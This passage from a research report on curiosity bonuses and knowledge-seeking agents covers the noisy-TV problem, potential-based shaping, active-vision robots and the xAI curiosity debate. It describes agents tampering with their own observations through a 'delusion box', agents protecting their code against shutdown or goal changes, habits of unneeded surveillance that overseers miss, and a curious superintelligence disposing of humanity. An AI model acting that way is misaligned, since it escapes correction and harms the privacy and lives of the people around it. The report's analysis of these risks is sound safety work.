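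A curious agent can get stuck on randomness even without a television. In their paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues also rewarded an agent for prediction error in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards are very rare. The agent ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the boundary could never predict whether its next step would take it across, and the prediction errors kept earning it reward. Its final average score was 400, compared with 8,152 for an agent with the distillation bonus and 4,753 for an average human player.

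*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in a maze that carried a television and could watch fresh static at any time. Agents given a random network distillation bonus did worse than agents with no bonus, and so did agents rewarded for disagreement between models. Only the paper's own method did better than no bonus, scoring about 0.9 compared with 0.85. It stores past surprises in a memory and rewards a new surprise only if it is unlike the earlier ones.

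### Newer remedies

Most remedies try to separate what the agent doesn't know yet from what nobody could predict. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict both the next observation and how far off that prediction is likely to be because of noise. The agent's bonus is the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted noise. In small grid worlds with a television that the agent could switch on, this agent explored widely while an ordinary prediction-error agent got stuck. But the model needs time to learn which events are noisy, and until then the agent gets a larger bonus for watching them.

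Rewarding learning progress is an old idea that avoids having to estimate the noise, but the simple version can reward an agent for watching random events, because the model's error on them rises and falls by chance and each drop looks like improvement. In a test reported in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent with a simple one-step measure of progress spent only 14.6% of early training and 32.2% of late training in the part of its world that it could learn to predict.

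*Learning Progress Monitoring*, which Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, introduced, deals with this by averaging. A second network learns how large an error the previous version of the model would be expected to make in a given situation. The bonus is

expected error of the previous model − actual error of the current model

with both errors on a logarithmic scale. On pure noise the two terms soon match on average. Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise and the model, this bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

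In a first test, the model saw pairs of handwritten digits, some predictable and others with a random second digit. The new bonus was similar for both kinds from the start and fell to zero after about 150 steps. The subtraction method's bonus took about 400 steps to do so and was higher for the random pairs in the meantime. In a three-room maze with no noise, a rival method that rewards observations unlike those already seen in the same episode did slightly better. Learning Progress Monitoring explored the most when a wall displayed static or when the agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood idle.

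Hou and colleagues also measured how much of a simulated car's possible positions and speeds each agent visited, with and without an action that replaced its observations with noise:

| Bonus | Visited without noise | Visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
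| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Noise reduced the new method's exploration the least, but three of the other methods (one of them not in the table) explored about 90% of the space without noise. Each method was run only five times, and under noise the new method's lead over the disagreement method is smaller than the variation between its own runs.

The most recent remedy, proposed in *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), refines disagreement to stop an agent that plans several steps ahead from collecting the full bonus at every step for probing the same gap in its knowledge. The new bonus starts from the disagreement between models at each step and subtracts the part that earlier steps in the plan already account for. In three grid-world tasks with a television, the new method and a simpler one that also relies on disagreement alone kept succeeding,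 while the other five methods compared dropped to almost no successes. The paper says that disagreement is immune to noise by construction, because models trained on the same noise all come to predict its average.

That is true once the models have seen enough of the noise. With less experience they can still disagree about it, which may be why disagreement did badly with the carried television. Disagreement also did badly in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (2020), where a simulated observer had to divide its attention among several agents, some moving in a lifelike way and others at random. Observers rewarded for disagreement, or by random network distillation, learned less efficiently than an observer that looked around at random. An observer rewarded for learning progress turned to the lifelike agents early on and looked away once it could predict them.

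This last result is encouraging about noise but less so about privacy, because the remedies for the noisy-TV problem reward observations an agent can learn from, whether or not its task requires them. They make unneeded sensing more efficient without preventing it. In a home, the things that move in complicated but learnable ways are mostly people, so a household robot with a well-designed learning-progress bonus might ignore the static on the television and watch its owners until it could predict what they would do. The document in the study is also learnable, so a bonus for information gain still gives 3 bits of reward for reading its title.

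### When a bonus misleads

Lidayan and colleagues explain what the noisy television has in common with other failures. They describe a learning agent by its physical situation s together with its history h, which is everything it has observed so far. V*(s, h) is the reward that an ideal learner could expect from that point on. If h₀ is the history at the start, before the agent has learned anything, this value splits into two parts:

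V*(s, h) = [V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀)] + V*(s, h₀)

The part in brackets is the *value of information*, the extra reward the agent can expect from its present situation because of what it has learned. This is Howard's measure applied to everything the agent has learned so far rather than to one fact. The remaining part, the *value of opportunity*, is what the situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing. Standing next to a known goal has a high value of opportunity. If the agent has searched an empty part of a maze, the value of information is positive because it has less left to search.

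Common learning algorithms tend to underestimate the value of information because they act as if their beliefs will never change. A curiosity bonus can correct this if it rises and falls with the value of information. Prediction error is a reasonable guide to that value in a maze where every surprise is a new room, but it stays high in front of a television showing unpredictable images, even though the information there has no value.

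The same account covers the opposite mistake. Some designers *penalise* surprise because they consider unpredictable situations dangerous and so low in value of opportunity. That makes sense for a driverless car near erratic traffic, but in a safe building it can produce an agent that stares at a blank wall. Lidayan and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that takes detours around Times Square because it can't predict the advertisements. They also note that information gain, which doesn't reward watching static, could still distract an agent where there are many irrelevant things to learn.

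### Bonuses that cancel out

Choosing a bonus that matches the true value is difficult, since a designer who knew the true value would hardly need a bonus. Lidayan and colleagues therefore also look for bonuses that do no lasting harm when they are wrong. They extend a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues on *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a potential φ, a number that expresses how desirable the agent's situation and knowledge are. The bonus at each step is

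γ × φ(history now) − φ(history one step ago)

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step it has to wait for them.

To see why these bonuses cancel, suppose the potential is the number of bits the agent knows about the document in the study, and γ is 0.9. Looking through the door raises the potential from 0 to 3, so the bonus is 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7. At every later step the potential stays at 3, so the bonus is 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3. The discounted sum of these later bonuses is −2.7, which cancels the bonus for looking. The initial bonus can encourage a learner that doesn't yet see far ahead to look, but over the agent's whole life the bonuses add the same amount whatever it does, so they can't change which strategy is best.

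The paper proves that bonuses of this form never change which learning strategy is best, and that they are the only bonuses with this guarantee in every environment. The theorem applies to meta-learning, in which an outer training process searches for a good way to learn. A second theorem covers ordinary reinforcement learning, but it requires a potential that has an upper limit and never falls during training, such as the number of different rooms the agent has ever visited. The potential must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on the best policy for the combined reward is also nearly the best for the task.

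The researchers tested this on *Mountain Car*, a standard problem in which a car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to a flag and must first climb the opposite slope to build up speed. The car loses one point per step until it reaches the flag or the episode ends. A direct bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley made the car climb higher early in training, but it later learned to avoid the flag because reaching it would end the episode and stop the bonus. When the researchers used the greatest distance *so far* as a potential, the car learned to reach the flag sooner than without a bonus, and it kept doing so.

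They also rebuilt the noisy-television test as a row of eight positions, with the television near the start and the only reward at the far end. With a large enough prediction-error bonus, the agent reliably learned to watch television and earned almost no task reward. The researchers then split the bonus into two parts, one for unfamiliar positions and one for the best accuracy the agent's model had reached so far on a fixed set of test cases. With this bonus, the agent found the reward sooner than an agent with no bonus. In another test, one of a hundred levers gave a reward. An agent with an ordinary bonus for variety found the right lever but kept returning to the others, which earned it only the bonus.

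These guarantees protect the task reward but don't prevent unneeded sensing. For example, the two equally long routes to the cupboards remain equally good after adding a bonus that cancels out, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the agent will take. If training with the bonus happened to make the agent favour the route past the study, it can keep taking that route and still be optimal. A designer who wants the robot to stay away from the study has to build that into the task, for example by subtracting reward for each look.

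### Useless novelty and useful secrets

An agent stuck watching television static has little in common with one that searches for the inspection schedule. The first watches only because of the curiosity bonus, since static has no value of information. The second would search even without a bonus, because the schedule is valuable to an agent that would cut corners when nobody checks. Designers notice the television problem because it ruins performance on the task, whereas an agent that gathers information strategically could do *better* on its task than one that doesn't.

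The noisy-TV experiments are therefore poor evidence for instrumental information gathering. But they show that agents can learn sensing policies their designers didn't intend, and that changing what the bonus measures can change these policies.

A reward for information can also lead agents to pursue other goals as a means of getting it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents trained only on the distillation bonus picked up keys, because keys open doors to rooms they haven't seen. Agents trained on curiosity alone also tended to avoid dying, which Burda and colleagues attribute to death returning them to the start of the game, where nothing is new. The agents received no direct reward for collecting keys or surviving. An agent with no goal but knowledge would take this kind of instrumental behavior further.

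*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for curiosity that could help tell the cases apart. The test offers an agent several actions that are about equally good for the task and checks whether it prefers the more informative ones. It then removes the curiosity signal and checks whether the preference disappears. If it does, the signal was responsible, but if the preference remains, the agent may have a use for the information or may have kept a habit.

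### Does the habit outlast the bonus?

A curiosity bonus usually exists only during training, but its absence doesn't by itself make the deployed agent less curious. Training uses the rewards to shape a policy, which then runs without them. If the designers keep the bonus until training ends, the deployed agent will at first behave as it did at the end of training.

The effect of further training without the bonus is less clear. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias a trained policy away from the best solution, and describes reducing the bonus over time. Once the bonus is gone, training on the task reward should remove habits that lower that reward. A robot that stops to look into the study delivers the cup late, so it learns not to stop. But if it only turns its camera as it passes, it loses no reward, and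 training doesn't discourage the habit. I expect these harmless-looking habits to last longest, and an overseer who judges the robot by how well it does its job would probably miss them.

No published experiment seems to have trained an agent with a curiosity bonus, removed the bonus, trained the agent further and then measured how much it still gathered information. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Lidayan and colleagues, in which an agent had ten pulls on two slot machines. One machine paid out 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent didn't know which was which. An outer training process shaped how the agent learned over those ten pulls. This process received the curiosity bonus, while the agent saw only the payouts.

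Without a bonus, the agents at first switched between machines too much and gradually learned to switch less. Agents given a bonus equal to the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid out first stayed with that machine, even if it was the bad one and had paid out only by luck. They never reached the best possible performance. When the same number was used as a potential, so that the bonuses cancelled out, the agents improved faster than without a bonus and still learned the best strategy.

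A training bonus can have a lasting effect on how an agent gathers information, even if the agent never observes the bonus. But in this experiment the bonus was present throughout training, and it left the agent exploring *too little*. The experiment doesn't show that an agent would keep seeking information after training without the bonus.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with the distillation bonus still switched on often kept doing dangerous things after they had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues think this may be because such states are hard to reach and so remain rare in the agent's experience. An agent may therefore explore most freely when it has nothing left to do for its task, which would be much of the day for a household robot.

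### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have also added curiosity bonuses to the training of language models, mainly to stop them from settling on one way of solving problems. These bonuses often use *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. *CDE* (2025) rewards answers with high perplexity, but caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the task reward, such as half, so an answer with no task reward gets no bonus. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards reasoning steps to which the model gave a low probability, and adds a penalty to stop a few very unlikely words from dominating the bonus.

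*Count Counts* (2025) uses a bonus based on visit counts and reports that giving it too often encourages aimless exploration, a problem similar to those seen in games. The method filters out isolated spikes in the bonus and scales down the rest. It also excludes irrelevant output, such as code in a mathematics task where the model cannot run it.

None of these bonuses rewards a model for finding out about the world. Amayuelas and colleagues make this criticism of two of the three, and of the field more widely. The bonuses measure how varied or unlikely the model's own text is, whereas curiosity in the older sense requires predictions about how the environment will respond. In their example, an agent studying a new material could generate many different hypotheses and test them in any order, but a curious agent would first run the experiment it expected to learn the most from. This is mildly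 reassuring for safety, because a bonus for unusual reasoning gives a model no direct incentive to gather more information, for example by opening another folder.

This could change, since some systems already reward language models for learning from their environment. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, which keeps a list of plain-English hypotheses about how its environment behaves and chooses actions based on what it might learn from them. Its best results came from rewarding prediction error, the same kind of bonus that fails when an agent is placed in front of a television, because its designers had trouble estimating learning progress. Another system, AutoDiscovery, records the confidence a model assigns to a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and steers its search towards the experiments that change that confidence most. Both work within limits that people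 set, such as a fixed collection of datasets. An agent with the same kind of reward and access to a company's files would have much more to explore.

Amayuelas and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Engländer and colleagues, which found that language-model agents discover information in their environment but fail to act on it. Such an agent could still invade somebody's privacy by opening the wrong file. But it would be bad at gathering information strategically, because information helps it reach a further goal only if it uses that information.

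## Would an agent that wanted only knowledge be safe?

An agent that wanted only knowledge would probably not be safe, although it would have less reason than a reward-seeking agent to deceive itself. The only goal of a *knowledge-seeking agent* is to gain information, whereas a curiosity bonus adds to the reward for some other task. Elsewhere in this report, information is mostly a means to something else, but for these agents, power, sensors and survival are useful because they bring in more information. The ideal versions of these agents rely on calculations that no computer can finish, so the evidence about them consists of proofs, informal arguments and a few small simulations.

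### Seeking surprise and seeking information

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed a knowledge-seeking agent as an alternative to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans to maximize expected reward. Orseau kept AIXI's way of forming beliefs and replaced the reward with a measure of knowledge.

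Suppose the agent gives each hypothesis ν a probability w(ν). Its overall prediction ξ is the average of what the hypotheses predict, weighted by these probabilities. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, set out two goals that such an agent could have. An *entropy-seeking agent* earns the surprisal of each observation e, −log₂ ξ(e). An *information-seeking agent*, which Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, introduced, earns its information gain about which hypothesis is true. The two goals are related by

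H(ξ) = information gain + Σ w(ν) H(ν)

The left side is the entropy-seeking agent's average reward, and the last term is noise that would remain even if the agent knew the true hypothesis.

For example, suppose an agent wants to learn about a sealed box that is equally likely to hold a red or a blue ball. It can open the box, ask a witness who is right 90% of the time, or watch a screen that shows one of eight patterns at random.

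| Action | Entropy of the observation | Information gain | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the box | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Ask the witness | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Watch the screen | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

The entropy-seeking agent watches the screen forever, which is the noisy-TV problem, and values the witness as highly as the box itself. The information-seeking agent opens the box. In a world without randomness, the noise term is zero, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two goals then coincide.

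However, small changes to the definition can change which action the agent prefers. Leike and Hutter describe a case where the world may end at any step. One action reveals which of two hypotheses is true, but it produces an observation only 10% of the time, and otherwise the world ends. Another action teaches the agent nothing and produces an observation half the time. If the agent's formula leaves out the possibility of the world ending without rescaling the remaining probabilities, the useless action scores 0.5 and the informative one 0.43. This happens because the formula counts uncertainty about whether the world will continue as knowledge gained. Rescaling the probabilities fixes the problem.

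Orseau and colleagues show that the information-seeking agent learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids inescapable traps. Avoiding traps protects the agent's learning but doesn't guarantee other people's safety. An action that ruined the world for everybody else would not count as a trap if the agent could keep learning afterwards.

### Knowledge-seeking agents in a grid world

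In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) built simplified versions of these agents that run in a web browser. They move around a ten-by-ten grid maze, where a dispenser on one tile gives a reward with 75% probability. In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", Aslanides put a source of random observations next to the starting position. Two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched it, while the information-seeking agent explored normally.

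Aslanides also measured how much of the maze each agent visited in 200 steps without the added noise source, averaged over 50 runs. In one version, the agents knew everything except the dispenser's location. In the other, they treated every tile as a separate unknown.

| Agent | Only the dispenser unknown | Every tile unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2% | 98.8% |
| Entropy-seeking, reward −ξ(e) | 66.2% | 86.9% |
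| Entropy-seeking, reward −log₂ ξ(e) | 65.9% | 72.7% |

When only the dispenser was unknown, the results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points. An information-seeking agent that found the dispenser had nothing left to learn, so it valued every action equally and wandered at random. The entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser because its payouts were the only thing they still could not predict. They collected more reward than an agent designed to maximise reward, which Aslanides could not explain.

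The information-seeking agent had the same goal in both columns, but its hypotheses in the second gave it much more to learn. A designer could therefore limit what an agent looks for by limiting its hypotheses. If a household robot's model has no variable for the document in the study, the robot gains nothing by reading it. But this protection doesn't work for the ideal agents, because their hypotheses include every computable environment.

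### The delusion box

The best argument for an agent that wants knowledge rather than reward is that knowledge is harder to fake. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The box runs the program on the world's response and passes the result to the agent. The box represents any real way for an agent to tamper with its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

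Suppose a reward-seeking agent believes with probability *p* that it has a delusion box. The highest possible reward per step is 1, and the agent expects an average of *r* if it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau compare two bounds:

use the box: at least *p* × 1

leave it alone: at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × 1

The agent should use the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). If honest work earns *r* = 0.5, the agent has to be more than two-thirds sure that the box exists, and if honest work earns 0.9, about 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become that confident.

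They argue that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. An agent whose goal is defined by what it observes can program the box to show that the goal has been met. An agent rewarded for correct predictions can make the box show something easy to predict, but then it no longer sees the world.

A knowledge-seeking agent gains little from the box because the agent wrote the box's program and already knows what it will show. In Muehlhauser's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau says that knowledge "cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". While the box replaces its observations, the agent can't tell which of the possible worlds containing such a box it lives in. To find out, it has to observe the real world. Ring and Orseau conclude only that the agent won't use the box *consistently*, so it might still try it out.

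Aslanides demonstrated the reward-seeking half of this argument in the grid world. One tile let the agent alter its sensors so that every observation came with a reward of about 10¹⁶. The agent searched for the dispenser until this tile was within the six steps it could plan ahead. It then went straight to the tile and did nothing useful afterward.

The general claims are less certain than their formal notation makes them look. Ring and Orseau call them "statements" supported by "arguments", and Hibbard comments in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) that the arguments about the reward-seeking, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are not complete proofs. The argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only one that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau only expect that an agent that is still learning would behave similarly.

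Their knowledge-seeking agent is also entropy-seeking. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard points out that the argument assumes the box cannot generate random noise. Orseau concedes to Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent might watch static on a detuned television forever, and that one could call this self-delusion. The information-seeking agent should resist a noisy box too, since it learns nothing from noise.

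### Staying alive to learn

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it behaves as its designers intended. But an agent that reliably pursues knowledge could still harm people in the process.

The second half of their paper, in which the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code, gives a reason to worry. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best strategy for a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box is to use the box and protect its code, so it acts as if its only goal were survival. A knowledge-seeking agent needs more than survival, because staying intact doesn't by itself teach it anything. But it still has to stop the environment from changing its code to keep choosing informative actions. An overseer who wanted to shut it down or give it another goal would threaten its learning.

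Hibbard argues that knowledge-seeking agents are prone to the same unintended instrumental actions as other agents. Adding cameras or improving their resolution would let an agent learn more. An agent that benefits from observations also has a reason to seek information that people consider secret. Most facts have no value of information for a given task, but this doesn't protect secrets from a knowledge-seeking agent, which has a reason to learn them even if they aren't useful.

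Hibbard thinks spying is avoidable, because an agent spies only if doing so raises its expected utility, and designers can in principle write a utility function that ranks outcomes without spying higher. But such an agent would no longer want only knowledge. Hibbard also suggests using the knowledge-seeking goal temporarily, to help an agent learn a model of its environment before it switches to a goal defined in terms of that model. The agent would then have an incentive to gather information for its own sake only during training, when designers could restrict what it can reach.

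### The dispute over "maximally curious" AI

In 2023, Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safety strategy for his new company, xAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes his argument that an AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is more interesting than no humanity. "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars," he said. Musk preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

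The theory partly supports this argument. An information-seeking agent that destroys something before studying it loses whatever it could have learned from it. If the agent plans far ahead, it has a reason to preserve complicated things that it doesn't yet understand, such as people.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest, as scientists did after building colonies of contented rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to less pleasant experiments. An intact society also may not be the most efficient way to study people. Alexander thinks a curious superintelligence would be more likely to scan everyone, dispose of the originals and run simulations.

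These objections apply even to the information-seeking agent, because its formula counts only bits and has no term for anybody's welfare. It has reason to preserve people only while it expects to learn more from them than from other uses of the same resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all would be lethal, since happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient means of producing truths. This argument about resources applies even if the AI has no interest in experimenting on anybody.

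Alexander's other main objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different goals could produce that behaviour. An AI that explored Mayan ruins and the moons of Neptune might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It could achieve this by destroying the solar system, because it would then know everything about the empty space that remained. Or it might value complexity and replace people with random noise, which is more complex.

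The formal work partly answers these two cases. An information-seeking agent doesn't count noise as information, and it gains nothing from making the world trivial to predict. A prediction-seeking agent would prefer the empty solar system, and an entropy-seeking agent would prefer the noise. But this distinction helps only if designers can give the agent exactly the right definition, and Alexander argues that they can't. The three agents could behave very similarly during training and differ only once they had enough power to remake their surroundings.

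Alexander also thinks an AI that follows orders is easier to correct. Musk could order such an AI to be curious and then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. An AI whose basic goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, but says it can't be the whole alignment strategy.

### Adding preferences

An obvious compromise is to give the agent preferences as well as curiosity. *Active inference*, a theory of perception and action that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, does this in one formula. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*:

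G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log₂ p(o))

The information gain is about the hidden state of the world. The distribution p represents the agent's preferences by giving high probability to the observations o the agent is supposed to seek. For a household robot, seeing the cup delivered would have high probability under p.

If the designers make p the same for every observation, the preference term no longer affects the choice, and the agent seeks only information about the hidden variables in its own model. If they instead remove the information term, the agent seeks the observations it prefers, much like a reward-seeking agent whose reward is log₂ p(o). It may still look for information, but only if it considers, when planning, how it could use what it learns.

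With both terms, the agent trades one against the other at a fixed rate. One bit of information makes up for an observation being half as probable under p. In this report's opening example, reading the title of the document in the study gives the robot 3 bits. If the robot must choose between reading the title and delivering the cup, and the delivery is certain to succeed and gives it no information, it delivers the cup only if p makes seeing the cup delivered more than 2³ = 8 times as probable as seeing the title. Otherwise, it reads the title.

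Making the preference stronger has its own drawback. The preferences are about observations, which the delusion box can fake. By Ring and Orseau's reasoning, an agent with strong enough preferences would program the box to show it a delivered cup. The information term would give the agent a reason to return to the real world, but also a reason to go to the study. Designers can avoid some of this by counting only information about variables that matter to the task, and by defining preferences over states of the world, as Hibbard recommends, but neither is built into the formula.

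### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more radical alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* (2025). Their *Scientist AI* would explain the world without having goals in it. A world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and a second component would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. The system would seek knowledge only in the sense that training made its explanations more accurate. It wouldn't choose actions to obtain more data, so it would have no reason of its own to add cameras or resist being switched off.

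This works best if someone else supplies the data. But Bengio and colleagues also want the system to speed up research, and science requires choosing experiments. Experiments are sensing actions, and the standard way to rank them is by expected information gain, the same quantity an information-seeking agent maximises.

Suppose two theories of a disease are equally likely. Old medical records would point to the right one 80% of the time, which would provide 0.28 bits of information. Deliberately infecting people would settle the question and provide a full bit. A system that ranked the two options by information gain alone would put the infections first, even though it doesn't want anything.

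Bengio and colleagues propose a safeguard in which the same system estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause serious harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. They intend this mainly as a guardrail for other AI agents, but it could also screen experiments. It would depend on the system estimating harm well in unfamiliar situations. Those estimates are likely to be least certain where existing theories make different predictions, which is also where experiments are most informative.

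The time span the ranking covers also matters. If researchers ask which single experiment would tell them most about a disease, building a bigger laboratory scores zero, because by itself it reveals nothing about the disease. But if they ask for the programme of experiments that would teach them most over ten years, the plan may start with acquiring a bigger laboratory, money, computing power and access to patients' files, for the reasons Hibbard describes.

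The arrangement is safest when people ask narrow questions, review each proposed experiment and decide whether to run it. They will be tempted to automate those steps because waiting for approval slows research. If a robotic laboratory runs whichever experiment ranks highest and feeds the results back, the combined system chooses its own observations to gain information. It is then a knowledge-seeking agent, even though the part that explains the data has no goals.

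## What do agents look at when training lets them choose?

Agents mostly look at things that help with their task. The evidence comes from robots that steer their own cameras, models that pick which examples people should label for them, and models that zoom into photographs while answering questions. Researchers usually test whether letting the system choose what to look at improves its performance. They rarely count the looks it didn't need or check what those looks revealed.

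### Training movement and gaze together

A robot that controls its camera has to learn how to move and where to look at the same time. This is hard because a good view helps only a robot that knows how to act on it, and the robot can't learn to act well while its views are poor. Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, trained a motor policy and a sensory policy on one shared reward:

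reward = task reward − β × (1 − p)

A separate network receives the agent's views before and after each step and predicts which motor action the agent took. The agent loses reward when the network gives the true action a low probability p, and β sets the size of this penalty. The agent is therefore penalized for choosing views that don't show the effects of its own actions.

Shang and Ryoo tested this on 26 Atari games in which the agent saw only a movable window, such as 50 by 50 pixels of an 84 by 84 screen. With that window, their agent scored 0.805 on a scale where 1 is the score of an ordinary agent that sees the whole screen. It scored 0.421 without the penalty, and an agent whose window jumped at random scored 0.367. When they added a blurred view of the rest of the screen, their agent beat the full-screen agent in 13 of the 26 games. The full-screen agent still learned faster when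 training ran five times as long.

In *Battle Zone*, the agent kept its window on the gunsight and on the places where enemies appear. In *Boxing*, it followed the action, though not perfectly. Agents with larger windows spread their looks more evenly over the screen, possibly because an agent with a narrow view misses something whenever it looks at the wrong place, so idle looking lowers its task reward. A robot with a wide view or several cameras would lose less reward from idle looking.

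### Robots with steerable eyes

Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Eye, Robot*, put a swivelling mechanical eye at the base of a real robot arm. The arm learned by copying people who operated it by remote control while a 360-degree camera recorded the surroundings. The eye learned by reinforcement:

1. The eye picks a direction, and the computer cuts the matching view out of the 360-degree recording.
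2. The arm's policy uses that view to predict how the arm should move next.
3. The computer compares this prediction with what the human operator did.
4. The closer the two paths are, the more reward the eye gets.

One robot had a swivelling camera and was not shown where to point it during training. It was tested on five tasks spread over a wide arc around its arm. In one task, putting an eraser on a shelf, it succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 100% for a robot with a camera on its wrist and 0% for one with a fixed external camera. But when somebody moved the shelf after the robot had picked up the eraser, the robot with the swivelling camera succeeded in every trial and the one with the wrist camera in only 10%.

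The robot's eye swept back and forth until it found what the arm needed, then moved on to the next object when the arm was ready for it. It also learned to watch people putting an object down, because this helped predict where the object would be. A robot can therefore learn to watch people without being rewarded specifically for doing so. In another test, a person placed a yellow cup nearby as a distraction. A version of the eye without a sharper centre of vision paid more attention to the person's hand and could lose track of the button it was supposed to follow. Kerr and colleagues describe these behaviours but don't measure how often the eye looked at people.

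In a follow-up, *EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026), the designers wrote a short list of objects for each task. One policy picked a target from the list and another turned the gaze towards it. The robot succeeded in 66.5% of trials across seven physical tasks, about 40 percentage points more than a robot with the same camera but no gaze control. In a wrench task with distracting objects on the table, it made the correct first grasp in 20 of 25 trials, compared with 3 of 25 without gaze control. It completed the whole task in only 5 of the 25 trials.

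The list keeps the robot's gaze on the task, but the robot hasn't learned to avoid looking at other things. The gaze determines which part of the image the robot processes in detail. The camera is fixed and covers the whole table, so a person at the edge of the picture would still be recorded.

Judging which looks are unneeded is also difficult. During parts of a task with a marker pen, the robot gazed at a pencil pouch that was always in roughly the same place, and the researchers suggest it was using the pouch as an anchor. In simulation, they recorded which object the gaze pointed to most closely during each stage of a task. This measure can't detect off-task looking, because even a look at a blank wall would count as a look at the object nearest the line of gaze.

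Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) used imitation instead of reinforcement learning in *Act, Sense, Act*. They trained a wheeled humanoid robot on about 22 hours of recordings of people's head and hand movements, then on recordings of the robot under remote control. Across five tasks, such as finding a croissant outside its initial view or opening a cabinet to find a bottle, the robot succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% to 16.7% for four other systems. Some of these turned the robot's head at random or always to the same side, which looked like searching. The researchers call this "illusory exploration".

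The humanoid also has a component that predicts whether it has enough information to start the next part of the task. This prompts it to stop searching once it succeeds, but not if the object is missing. In a ten-minute test, the researchers took the croissant away and the robot kept scanning the scene until they put it back. The search was part of the task, but a robot that did this in a home could film a lot of other things. Li and colleagues measured how long searches took and how often they succeeded, but they did not measure what else came into view.

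### Why task reward doesn't discourage other looks

The clearest evidence about task reward comes from *LEAP* (Gökbakan, Caron and Souères, 2026), in which the researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot without rewarding it for sensing. The robot had to cross dangerous ground to a goal it could find only by looking. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, and lost reward for falling and for each moment that passed. Walking off to look at something and coming back didn't change its total progress, so the robot lost reward only for the time the detour took. Turning the camera while walking took no extra time.

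They compared four ways of controlling the camera on ground the robot hadn't seen in training:

| Camera control | Success | Where the camera pointed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 34.5% | Straight ahead |
| Scripted sweep | 74.2% | Broadly from side to side |
| Learned | 92.7% | Mostly forwards and down |
| Learned, with a map provided | 97.3% | Into one corner of its range |

The robot without a map learned to survey the ground and then look where it was going. The robot with a map didn't need its camera, which drifted to the limit of its range and stayed there. Its reward would have been the same if the camera had ended up facing a study door. The researchers take this difference between the robots as evidence that the gaze of the robot without a map serves the task.

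This follows from how reinforcement learning works. Training estimates the *advantage* of each action, which is how much more reward the action leads to than the agent would expect on average in that situation:

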